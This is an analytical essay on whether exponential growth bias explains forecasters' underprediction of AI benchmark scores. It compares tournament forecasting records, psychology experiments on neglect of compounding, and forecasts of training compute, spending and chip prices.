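# Does exponential growth bias explain why forecasters underpredicted AI benchmark progress?

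## The claim, the forecasts and how to test one against the other

Since 2020, forecasters have often underestimated how well AI models would do on benchmarks. In August 2021, forecasters competing for prize money expected the best model to solve 12.7% of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by June 2022. The actual figure was 50.3%. A common explanation for such misses is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant percentage because people project it in something close to a straight line.

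The complaint that people don't understand exponential growth is older than today's AI models. The physicist Albert Bartlett considered "our inability to understand the exponential function" the greatest shortcoming of the human race. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) take up his complaint in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* and write that AI "may be another example". *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) also starts from Bartlett and attributes to humans "a cognitive bias toward linear extrapolation". Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, made the same complaint in the title of a September 2025 essay, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*.

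AI's growth rates are high enough for exponential growth bias to cause large errors. O'Neill and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, and that the difficulty of the tasks models can complete doubles about every seven months. Doubling every seven months would produce more than a thousandfold increase in six years. Someone who expected every year to add only as much as the first would predict about a fifteenfold increase. The essay *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* compares this to early 2020, when journalists treated 300 coronavirus infections outside China as a reason not to be alarmed, although the number was doubling rapidly.

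These writers mostly have the public and policymakers in mind. Nathan Meikle and Bryan Bonner, two business-school researchers, came closer to testing the claim. *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* (University of Kansas, 2024) reports that they ran two experiments with several hundred people in the United States and concluded that the bias does lead people to underestimate AI. Participants also rejected the unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. The bias cannot explain this, and Meikle attributes it to motivated reasoning, the habit of believing what one would like to be true. The results may not carry over to practised forecasters predicting a test score one year ahead, because the participants were different people answering questions about humans and AI decades from now.

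Some readers do apply exponential growth bias to AI forecasts. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that progress in language models had surprised both machine-learning researchers and superforecasters, generalist forecasters who had been accurate in earlier tournaments. One commenter blamed a conservatism among experts that "doesn't correctly appreciate (rapid) exponential growth". Another replied that experts also find it hard to adopt a new paradigm, and that in transport they consistently overestimate.

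### The argument in four premises

As an explanation of the forecasting record, the claim comes to this:

1. Forecasts of AI progress were systematically low.
2. The quantities that people forecast grew exponentially.
3. Forecasters extended those quantities in roughly straight lines.
4. No other cause accounts for the misses as well.

The argument depends on all four. Forecasts could all be low even if progress were not exponential, and a forecaster who understands exponential growth can still choose too low a growth rate.

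Whether growth was exponential depends on the quantity. O'Neill and colleagues cite computing power and task difficulty, but many of the best-known misses concern the percentage of a fixed set of problems that a model solves. That percentage cannot keep doubling; the record on MATH was 6.9% in August 2021, and four doublings would take it past 100%.

Even the growth in task length is disputed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) and concluded that the period of fastest growth had already passed. The blog Astral Codex Ten replied in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* that the next model released had a longer time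 horizon than their curve predicted.

### Benchmarks and probability forecasts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models, usually by the percentage solved. Cotra and Piper describe the two that matter most in the early records, MATH and MMLU. MATH contains free-response questions from contests for strong high-school students. When it came out in January 2021, the best model solved about 7%, and the computer science undergraduates who tried it scored between 40% and 90%. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. Random guessing scores about 25%, GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020, and expert level is just under 90%.

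Forecasters usually predict the best score any model will have reached by a given date under stated rules, and those rules can make a large difference. Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning professor who commissioned the 2021 contest, gives the MATH record for June 2023 as 69.6% in *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023). Soon afterwards GPT-4 reached 84.3% by running code, but that score did not count because the question assumed that models had no calculator.

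Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish between them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) sets that point at 90% for FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a mathematics PhD student several days.

A careful forecast is a probability distribution, which assigns a chance to each possible outcome. Murphy and colleagues ask their panel for three points on that distribution, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. When asked what share of US work hours generative AI will assist in 2030, the typical expert gave 9% as the 25th percentile and 18% as the 50th, or median. That expert saw a three-in-four chance that the share would be at least 9% and an even chance that it would be above 18%.

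A forecaster's 95th percentile is the value they think the result has only a 5% chance of exceeding. In mid-2022, a group of superforecasters put their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH record at 55%. The actual record passed 55% a year early, though the group had raised its forecast by then. Steinhardt's own predictions for June 2023 did better. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, so he was slightly too high on MATH and somewhat too low on MMLU, but both results were well within the range he expected.

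A single result above the 95th percentile is weak evidence of bias, since even a perfect forecaster will see one in every twenty questions on average. Over many questions, the outcomes of sound forecasts should be spread evenly across the percentiles, with about half above the median. If well over half are above it, the forecasts were too low. Javier Prieto used this test in a 2023 analysis for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, after reversing the scale on questions where a lower number meant faster progress.

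The test has limits. Scores on MATH and MMLU both rise when a better language model appears, so two surprises in one year may not be independent. An outcome can also fall in the tail of a forecast because the forecaster's distribution was too narrow, which is overconfidence rather than exponential growth bias. A participant in the 2021 contest recalled in a comment on Steinhardt's post that the software had capped how wide a distribution people could enter.

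### The forecasting records

Most of the evidence comes from five collections of forecasts. Open Philanthropy commissioned one from the forecasting site Metaculus, and Steinhardt another from a similar platform, Hypermind. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants tried to change each other's minds. It describes the design in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose membership it sets out in *Introducing LEAP*. The remaining survey comes from the AI Digest, which found its respondents mainly through social media and its newsletter, as Epoch AI explains in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

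| Record | Who forecast | When | What they forecast about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus AI progress tournament | Metaculus users, roughly 25 to 100 per question | Commissioned in 2019; horizons from six months to over six years | 111 questions on benchmark scores, computing hardware, numbers of papers and economic indicators |
| Hypermind contest | About 60 to 70 Hypermind users | August 2021 | Best scores on four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, each June from 2022 to 2025 |
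| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | 169 superforecasters and domain experts | June to October 2022 | Scores on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY; the year of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | 421 respondents, most with some AI experience | About a year ahead | Scores on five benchmarks, OpenAI's risk ratings, AI company revenue and public concern |
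| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public | Monthly since June 2025 | Benchmark scores, time horizons, adoption, investment and social effects |

These records mostly support the premise that forecasts were low, at least for benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters in the persuasion tournament gave the actual outcomes of the four AI questions an average probability of 9.7%, while domain experts gave them 24.6%.

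The expert panel made a similar mistake three years later. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to reach 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey closed, but one reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which the model had solved five.

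The other two records are less uniform. Prieto found that the Metaculus crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks, but he found no bias in either direction when he pooled all the questions. The AI Digest's respondents did well. Their median forecast came within one percentage point on FrontierMath and was about seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. Their worst benchmark miss was on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, where they were 20 points too low. The respondents were unusual in that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their results show that underprediction is avoidable but are weak evidence about typical experts.

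### Why a low forecast does not reveal its cause

Five other explanations compete with exponential growth bias:

- Scores on a fixed test follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again near the ceiling, so that neither a straight line nor an exponential describes them.
- New methods produce jumps, rises much larger than the earlier trend implied.
- Forecasters anchor: they stay too close to the current score or to a first impression of how hard the problems look.
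- Forecasters do not know the research on scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute.
- The trend speeds up after people have made their forecasts. Cotra predicted time horizons for 2026 in mid-January, and by early March, she writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), her figure already looked clearly too conservative.

Different kinds of reasoning can produce the same low forecast. Suppose three people start from the MATH record of 6.9%. One expects a gain of 5.8 percentage points, another expects the score to grow by 84%, and a third raises the current score a little because the problems look very hard. All three could forecast 12.7%, but only the first, who added a fixed number of points as if the score grew linearly, showed exponential growth bias.

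The size of the miss isn't enough to tell them apart. If someone forecasts several successive years, we can also check whether the yearly increases are equal, which suggests a straight-line projection, or growing. Written reasons help too, but only a few dozen of the 421 people who answered the AI Digest survey explained their forecasts. Epoch AI found 22 of the 33 explanations on the revenue question vague. In some of these, forecasters claimed to extend previous trends without identifying the trend.

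A third check is to compare forecasts with a mechanical extrapolation of past trends. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for the persuasion tournament and found that individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that continued the current trend. But the comparison covered all 38 questions with known answers, many of them about rare events or quantities that change slowly, so it is weak evidence about forecasts of AI scores in particular.

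The most telling comparison is probably between forecasts of benchmark scores and forecasts of quantities that have no ceiling and did grow exponentially, such as the computing power used in training. If exponential growth bias is the main cause, forecasters should have underpredicted both. If they underpredicted only the scores, the cause more likely lies in how scores behave or in how forecasters judge the benchmarks.

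## Exponential growth bias and the errors it predicts

The usual definition of exponential growth bias is "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them ...", from Stango and Zinman's *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009). In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016), Levy and Tasoff include the cause in their definition: people underestimate exponential growth because they neglect compounding, the growth on top of earlier growth.

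Both definitions are narrower than the common complaint that people don't understand exponentials. They exclude someone who compounds correctly from too low a growth rate, or someone who expects the growth to stop. Researchers rule out such cases in experiments by stating the growth rate or telling participants that nothing will interrupt the trend. AI forecasters get no such information, and many trends that start exponential level off.

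### The founding experiments

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first known experiment on exponential growth bias in 1975. They showed people the beginning of an exponentially growing series, either as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to extend it by intuition. Teichman and Zamir (2022) describe one such experiment in which 90% of the participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

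When people continued the series, their answers fit an exponential curve well, but with only a fraction of the true exponent. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, put that fraction at about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for those who saw graphs.

In one of their examples, an index stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years 1971 to 1975. If the growth continues, it reaches 22,026 in 1980. Someone who used a fifth of the exponent would forecast 181, 221, 270, 330 and 403 for the years 1976 to 1980. That is still exponential growth, but it would look almost straight on a graph. The 1980 forecast also falls between those from two straight lines that a person might draw by hand. Adding the average yearly increase gives 329 for 1980, and adding the latest yearly increase gives 613.

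Stango and Zinman looked for the bias in household finances, using a question about interest rates from US consumer surveys held in 1977 and 1983. According to Levy and Tasoff, 98% of people underestimated the interest rate on a debt when they knew the monthly repayments. People with larger errors had more short-term debt relative to their income, saved less and owned fewer stocks. One would expect this if they underestimated both the cost of borrowing and the return on saving, but a correlation in survey data can't prove that the bias was the cause. The experiments in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011) tested the bias more directly, and most participants expected 40 years of retirement savings to grow linearly.

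Levy and Tasoff measured the bias in 569 members of a US household panel. Each person answered ten questions about pairs of investments and earned up to 80 cents per question for accuracy. One question described $100 growing at 10% per period and asked what fixed sum would equal its value after 20 periods. The right answer is $673, while someone who ignored compounding would say $300. Although participants had a week, worked at home and could use any tool or ask anyone for help, a third gave answers that best fit purely linear growth, and only 4% compounded correctly throughout.

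### The one-parameter model

Levy and Tasoff describe each person by a single number, α, which measures how accurately that person compounds. Someone with α = 1 compounds correctly, and someone with α = 0 sees only linear growth. If a quantity starts at 1 and grows at rate i₁ in the first period, i₂ in the next and so on for T periods, its perceived final value is:

(1 + αi₁)(1 + αi₂) … (1 + αi_T) + (1 − α)(i₁ + i₂ + … + i_T)

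When the growth rate is the same in every period, this becomes (1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT, as if part of the interest compounded and the rest earned nothing further. Levy and Tasoff don't mean this as a literal description of how people think.

Suppose an AI model's time horizon is 1 hour and the horizon of later models doubles every seven months. The growth rate is 100% per seven-month period, so i = 1. After 28 months, or four periods, the true value is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 hours. With α = 0, the product is 1 and the sum is 4, which gives 5 hours. With α = 0.5, the product is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 5.1, and the sum is 2, which gives about 7 hours.

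| Months ahead | True value (hours) | Perceived value, α = 0.5 | Perceived value, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 14 | 4 | 3.3 | 3 |
| 21 | 8 | 4.9 | 4 |
| 28 | 16 | 7.1 | 5 |
| 56 | 256 | 29.6 | 9 |

The median α in Levy and Tasoff's sample was 0.53 and the mean was 0.60. A person at the median would expect 7.4 hours after 28 months, less than half the true figure.

The model fits some answers that the 1975 formula doesn't. That formula predicts that people will underestimate growth even after a single period, but about three-quarters of Levy and Tasoff's participants knew that $100 growing at 4% becomes $104. The model also accounts for overestimates. One question described an asset whose alternating gains and losses left its value unchanged. The gains were larger in percentage terms, so anyone who just added the percentages would expect growth, as 58% of participants did.

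The model is harder to apply to AI forecasts because its prediction depends on what the forecaster treats as one period. Levy and Tasoff point out that shorter periods lead to larger errors. If the forecaster thinks in months, the growth rate is about 10.4% per month and α = 0 gives 3.9 hours after 28 months. If the forecaster thinks in 14-month steps, each step quadruples the time horizon and α = 0 gives 7 hours. A forecaster who treats the whole 28 months as one step makes no error.

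Participants in these experiments also knew the growth rate, whereas a forecaster usually has to infer it from past results. In our example, the time horizon rose from half an hour to one hour in the previous seven months. A forecaster who adds another half hour every seven months predicts 3 hours, well below the 5 hours that the model gives for α = 0.

### Whether knowledge, tools or crowds remove the bias

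Many of the AI forecasters were experts or had proven forecasting records, and they could use a computer. Timmers and Wagenaar's participants were students who had 30 seconds per problem and were told not to use formal mathematics. If the bias disappears when people have time and a calculator, it can't explain much of the underprediction of AI progress.

Money and effort improve accuracy somewhat. In *Exponential-Growth Bias and Overconfidence* (2017), Levy and Tasoff had students answer 32 questions twice, first without pay and then with up to $25 at stake on one question chosen at random. In the group that worked without tools, the paid answers earned an average of $11.33, while the unpaid answers would have earned $7.89. Part of that gain may have come from seeing the questions a second time, and the paid average was still less than half the $25 maximum.

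The same experiment gave some students a spreadsheet. They earned 14 cents more than the students without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in the earlier national sample, the 6% of people who reported using an online calculator had a median α of 0.96, close to perfect. They chose to use one, so they may have been better at such problems to begin with. One plausible explanation for both results is that a tool mainly helps people who already know which calculation to do.

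Education protects only weakly against the bias. Levy and Tasoff found no link between α and schooling in the national sample. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots and found that those who knew more mathematics did better. But the bias also occurs among people with advanced mathematical education, according to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the protocol for a systematic review. In the 1975 experiment, Timmers and Wagenaar found that experienced people mainly gave larger numbers overall and hardly responded more to the growth rate itself.

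Knowing about the bias doesn't remove it either. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) questioned 459 students at Swiss universities in late March 2020, early in the coronavirus pandemic. One group estimated how many infections a country would have after 30 days if it started with 974 and the number grew by 26% a day. The correct answer is about a million. The median answer was 15,000, not far above the 8,600 that linear growth would give, and 90% of the group guessed too low. Yet 83% of the same group thought that most other participants had underestimated the number (Schonger and Sele 2021, *Intuition and exponential growth*). Teaching partly reduced the bias in some studies and did almost nothing in others.

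Changing the wording worked much better. When Schonger and Sele described the same growth as a doubling every three days, the median answer rose to 256,000. When they asked how long it would take to reach a million infections, the median answer was 30 days, which is correct. Graphs with a logarithmic scale, on which exponential growth forms a straight line, also helped Ciccione and colleagues' participants. Longer series don't help, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. AI researchers often express growth as a doubling time and plot it on a logarithmic scale, so people who follow their work should be less biased than the participants in most of these experiments.

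The effect of feedback is harder to judge. Levy and Tasoff's students learned their payment only at the end, so their results can't show whether people improve when someone scores their forecasts, as has happened many times with superforecasters.

Averaging many people's forecasts doesn't solve the problem, because it only cancels errors that point in different directions. Almost everyone in Levy and Tasoff's national sample erred in the same direction, with 96% having an α below 1. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. A few participants' guesses grew exponentially, but the average was nearly a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7%. The parallel with a forecasting crowd is imperfect because the participants were recalling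 recent news rather than forecasting.

No one in these experiments was asked to extend a series of AI results. Meikle and Bonner did ask about AI, but their questions concerned developments decades away. The experiments show that the bias is common and hard to remove from unaided judgement. Determining whether it affected forecasts of AI benchmarks requires examining the forecasts themselves.

### What the bias should look like in a forecasting record

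If neglect of compounding caused the misses, the record should contain several kinds of error:

1. Misses should grow with the forecast's horizon. In the time-horizon example, a person with α = 0 is right after seven months, expects 31% of the true value after 28 months and expects less than 4% of it after 56. Large misses on short forecasts therefore need either extremely fast growth or another explanation.
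2. Misses should be largest for quantities that grow fast and have no ceiling. Over 20 periods, ignoring compounding makes an estimate 25% too low at 5% growth and 55% too low at 10%. In Schonger and Sele's experiment, the share of people who answered too low rose from 65% at 9% daily growth to 90% at 26%. A benchmark score can't compound past 100%, and once it nears that limit a straight line may well overshoot it.
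3. Forecasters should be too low about other exponential quantities as well, such as computing power. The bias concerns the shape of the growth, not the subject matter. It is also fairly stable within a person: of 126 participants whom Levy and Tasoff classed as fully linear on one set of questions, 78 came out the same way on another.
4. The error should be small where the forecaster worked with growth rates. A person who writes down a doubling time, multiplies it out and still ends up too low has chosen too slow a rate. That is a mistake about AI, not about compounding.
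5. Forecasters who update should have to raise their numbers again and again. Levy and Tasoff show that a biased saver receives an unexpected windfall every period, because each new balance exceeds the one the saver had planned for. A forecaster who draws a fresh straight line from each new result would have the same experience.

Repeated upward revisions are the weakest evidence of the five, since a trend that keeps speeding up would produce them too.

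Forecasts of falling quantities would test this explanation much better if the experiments agreed on how people misjudge them. Suppose the cost of running a model halves every year. A forecaster who sees it fall from $200 to $100 and extends the trend in a straight line will expect it to reach zero a year later, but it will be $50. Linear thinking should therefore make people too optimistic about falling costs but too pessimistic about rising capabilities. Levy and Tasoff's results fit this prediction, because twice as many participants guessed too low as too high on questions about shrinking assets.

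Timmers and Wagenaar, however, asked 35 students to extend falling series and concluded that linear extrapolation could not explain the answers, because it would have exaggerated the decline. The best quarter of the students were accurate, and the others generally underestimated the decline, though much less than people underestimate a rise. A forecaster who expects AI prices to fall more slowly than they do might thus resemble these students, but could not be extending a straight line.

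### Comparing a forecast with three extensions of the data

The most practical way to look for the bias is to take only the results the forecaster could have seen on the day of the forecast and extend them in three ways.

The straight line adds the same amount each year. A line based on the average past increase can differ greatly from one based on the latest increase, as with the index from the 1970s, so it is worth drawing both. The exponential multiplies by the same factor each year. For a percentage score, the S-curve multiplies the odds of success (the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed) by the same factor each year. Converting those odds back into percentages gives a logistic curve. A quantity without a known ceiling, such as computing power, needs only the straight line and the exponential.

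Suppose the best score on a benchmark rose from 5% to 10% over the past year. The three extensions would be:

| Years ahead | Straight line | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 20% | 19% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% | 33% |
| 3 | 25% | 80% | 51% |
| 4 | 30% | 160% (impossible) | 69% |

A forecast of 25% for the third year would match the straight line. If the score then reached 51%, the forecaster would have missed the upward bend in the curve, but the exponential would have been less accurate than the straight line. If the forecaster had said 50% and the score had reached 80%, straight-line extrapolation could not explain the error, and we would look for a jump or a trend that sped up. A forecast of 12% is below even the straight line. A forecaster who gives it expects progress to slow down or is staying close to the current score, and neglect of compounding explains neither.

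Forecasts one year ahead are much less informative because the three curves differ by less than the ordinary uncertainty about next year's models. In the first row, the exponential and the S-curve are one percentage point apart, and the straight line is only four or five points lower.

Whatever the horizon, a forecast between the straight line and the exponential could come from someone who compounds only partly, with an α of about 0.5, or from someone who compounds perfectly and expects growth to slow, and the numbers alone don't show which. In an experiment, an answer below the exponential is wrong, but an AI forecaster who expected a slowdown may have had good reasons and been unlucky.

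The comparison also requires a past trend, and there was hardly one for MATH, the most famous miss. The record on MATH had barely moved between the benchmark's release and the contest of August 2021, so all three extensions would have stayed near 7%. The contest's forecast was 12.7%, so the forecasters can't have reached it by extending past MATH scores in a straight line.

The forecasters may have inferred a growth rate from other benchmarks or from progress in language models generally. Even then, neglect of compounding explains little of their error. If they predicted an 84% rise by using the right initial growth rate but ignoring compounding, correcting that mistake would raise their forecast to at most 16%, even with continuous compounding, compared with the actual score of 50.3%.

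## Forecasts of computing power and other quantities that grow exponentially

If forecasters neglect compounding, they should make their worst errors on quantities that grow quickly for years and have no ceiling. The clearest example in AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026), the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which means it has doubled every 5.2 months and increased about 10,000-fold. The estimate is fairly precise; elsewhere, Epoch AI reports a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold a year.

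Training costs have grown more slowly, by a factor of 3.5 a year, because a dollar buys more computation each year. AI chips' performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Even steep exponential growth can change pace. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

After three years of fivefold annual growth, training compute is 125 times its starting value. Someone who knew the growth rate but ignored compounding would expect it to be 13 times the starting value, about a tenth of the true figure.

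### The Metaculus tournament

The tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus in 2019 covered several fast-growing quantities as well as benchmark scores. The hardware questions included the best performance per dollar of a graphics chip and the combined speed of the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the 111 questions that had a clear answer by June 2023.

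Prieto used Metaculus's combined forecast at the moment each question closed. Across all 69 questions, these forecasts showed no overall bias, but they were too low on benchmark scores and too high on computing hardware and the number of new machine-learning preprints. They were also slightly too high on economic indicators, such as the market value of certain technology companies, but chance could explain that.

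Computing hardware has grown exponentially for decades, so if exponential growth bias led forecasters to assume linear growth, they should have underpredicted hardware by more than they underpredicted benchmarks. That is nearly the reverse of what happened.

Prieto warns against drawing strong conclusions from the results for hardware and preprints. Most TOP500 machines run numerical simulations rather than train AI models, and some of the fastest have no graphics chips. The number of preprints in a six-month period may depend more on the conference calendar than on underlying growth. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released or very soon after, so they don't cover the boom that followed.

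The warning about supercomputers matters for measuring AI progress, but less for testing exponential growth bias, which should affect forecasts of supercomputer speed whatever people use the machines for. A more serious problem for the test is that temporary events pushed some of the outcomes down. The biggest hardware misses came from a spike in the price of graphics chips, probably because the pandemic had disrupted supply while cryptocurrency miners were buying more of them. In such a year, even a forecaster who neglected compounding could make a forecast that was too high, so the hardware results are only weak evidence against the bias.

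The bias should also make longer-range forecasts less accurate, but Prieto found no sign of this. He used a log score, which is higher the more probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome. Forecasts about two years ahead scored no worse than forecasts less than one year ahead, even after he allowed for differences between the types of question. But the log score doesn't distinguish forecasts that were too low from those that were too high, and over two years the bias causes only a small error unless growth is very fast. At 20% growth a year, ignoring compounding gives an increase of 40% after two years instead of 44%, a difference that would be too small to detect amid the noise in the scores.

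The results were noisy. The forecasts had an average log score of 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of Metaculus's numerical questions, and about 30% of them did no better than a forecast that treated every value in the range as equally likely. Prieto found no common cause behind the biggest misses. When the crowd was too optimistic, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile of the crowd's forecast than between the 10th and the 50th, so overconfidence contributed to the errors.

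### Training compute

Metaculus users predicted training compute itself in a project with the data website Our World in Data. The project combined a public tournament with forecasts from about 20 professionals, whom Metaculus chose from the most accurate 2% of its users. They expected training compute to double about every ten months for at least the next few years, and their reasoning appears in Metaculus' February 2023 report, *Forecasting Our World in Data*.

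Over three years that is a 12-fold increase, compared with 125-fold at the rate Epoch AI has measured. The professionals' median forecast for the largest training run by 2025 was 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations, and the public tournament's forecast was 6.6 × 10²⁵. The largest known run, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, so the professionals' forecast was too low by a factor of 17 and the public's by a factor of 8.

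These forecasters did account for compounding, but they assumed too long a doubling time, although an earlier analysis had already put it at about six months. They worried about the cost of capital and energy, and about running out of training data. They expected that sometime between 2025 and 2040, growth in training compute would slow to the rate at which chips became cheaper. The 12-fold increase they forecast is close to what someone would expect who knew the true growth rate but ignored compounding, so on its own it would suggest exponential growth bias.

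Much the same group predicted the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer, and one professional explained his method. He started from the 2022 record of 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and multiplied it by 1.53 for each later year, the average annual growth factor since 2011. For his 75th percentile he used 1.74, the average since 1993. He also checked whether the growth was affordable. Given how quickly chips were improving, a factor of 1.53 would require spending on the top machine to rise by about 20% a year. He found that more plausible than the 40% required by the faster rate.

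This forecaster compounded correctly, but his forecast was too high. His method gives 3.9 × 10¹⁸ operations per second for 2025, while El Capitan, the fastest machine on that November's list, reached 1.8 × 10¹⁸. The professionals' median was 4.1 × 10¹⁸, more than twice the actual speed. So people who were far too low on one exponential quantity were too high on another, and they used growth rates for both. Metaculus lists estimating a growth rate and applying it to past data among the forecasters' most common methods.

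The professionals were unusually skilled, and people who estimate growth rates as a hobby are the least likely to treat exponential growth as linear. But most AI forecasting records come from groups with similar experience, so the professionals' methods are more relevant than the general public's.

### Spending on training

The best evidence for exponential growth bias comes from forecasts of what AI companies would spend. In 2022, forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) predicted how much the computing power for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar compares their answers with the forecast in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". Cotra estimated when companies could afford to train an AI that would transform the economy. She estimated the computation needed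 for training from comparisons with the human brain and evolution, then predicted how spending, chip prices and training methods would develop.

| Source | Cost of the largest training run | Yearly growth after that |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | $35 million in 2024 | 6% to 11% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | $60 million in 2024 | 6% to 20% |
| Cotra, 2020 | $1 billion in 2025 | 32% |
| Epoch AI's estimates | $60 million in 2023 | 250% |

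The tournament ranges come from a second comparison by Hadshar and run from the typical forecaster's low estimate to the typical high one. Epoch AI's 2023 model assumed that spending would grow by 34% to 91% a year, so even researchers who extended past trends expected much slower growth than the 250% Epoch AI now reports.

Costs of $60 million in 2023 would have risen to $210 million in 2024 at Epoch AI's current growth rate, or to $170 million at the slower rate in Cottier and Rahman (2024), *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*. By these estimates, the superforecasters' forecasts were too low by a factor of five or six, and the experts' by a factor of about three.

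Cotra came closer, even though she wrote two years earlier. The same two growth rates give a cost of $480 million to $735 million in 2025, so her forecast of $1 billion was probably too high, by a factor of at most about two. The true figure may be higher because she also counted models that companies never release, and she thought the largest of these cost two to eight times as much as the published ones. But for the years after 2025, she reasoned backwards from what a company might be able to pay for a single training run in 2040, about $100 billion, and concluded that the cost would double every two years at first and more slowly later. Recent growth has been several times faster.

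The superforecasters' forecast of training costs is almost the same as a straight line drawn from 2022. One tournament team thought that these costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure" for several years. An increase from $10 million in 2022 to $35 million in 2024 adds $12.5 million a year. From 2024 to 2050, the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling every 8.4 years, which gives about $300 million in 2050 and adds roughly $10 million a year on average.

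But the teams' written rationales show that some of them had calculated the exponential and rejected it. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling about every three and a half months. In one rationale, extending that trend to 2023 or 2024 gave a cost of $200 billion, more than the total budgets of the biggest companies. In another, the trend implied an experiment costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion by 2021, whereas GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. These forecasters understood how quickly exponential growth adds up, but they concluded from one failed exponential forecast that the growth was ending, when it was continuing at a slower rate.

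Forecasters who expected spending to plateau had other reasons too. Meta and Google were cutting costs, text for training was running short, and better chips and algorithms would make each experiment cheaper. One team wondered whether researchers had recently spent so much just to show off. According to Hadshar, forecasters with low estimates multiplied current costs by a modest factor, while those with high estimates started from company budgets or the price of past megaprojects and assumed that spending would quickly reach those levels. Choosing a modest factor could reflect neglect of compounding, but it could equally come from staying too close to the current figure.

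Discussion made some of the forecasts worse. The experts started with much higher figures than the superforecasters and lowered them after the two groups exchanged arguments. If the experts had neglected compounding in their first estimates, the discussion should have raised those estimates.

Later forecasts of AI spending and revenue were also low, though not always by much. In Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* contest, a small crowd's median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run was $127.7 million. The answer was $178 million, within the crowd's middle range of $60 million to $214 million. Respondents to the AI Digest survey underestimated AI companies' 2025 revenue, which, like training cost, has no fixed ceiling.

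### Chip prices and training efficiency

Two other questions in the persuasion tournament concerned exponential trends, and the forecasts point to mistakes other than neglect of compounding. For the price of computing power, the superforecasters' median for 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of the current figure was already outside their 90% interval. Hadshar reports that some forecasters had used outdated prices and unknowingly predicted that the lowest future cost would be above the cost at the time.

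The superforecasters also expected the price to halve only every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050. Chip performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, but progress is uneven, so it is too early to judge the forecast by this rate. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as companies switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecaster who expects physical limits to slow progress before 2050 may still be right.

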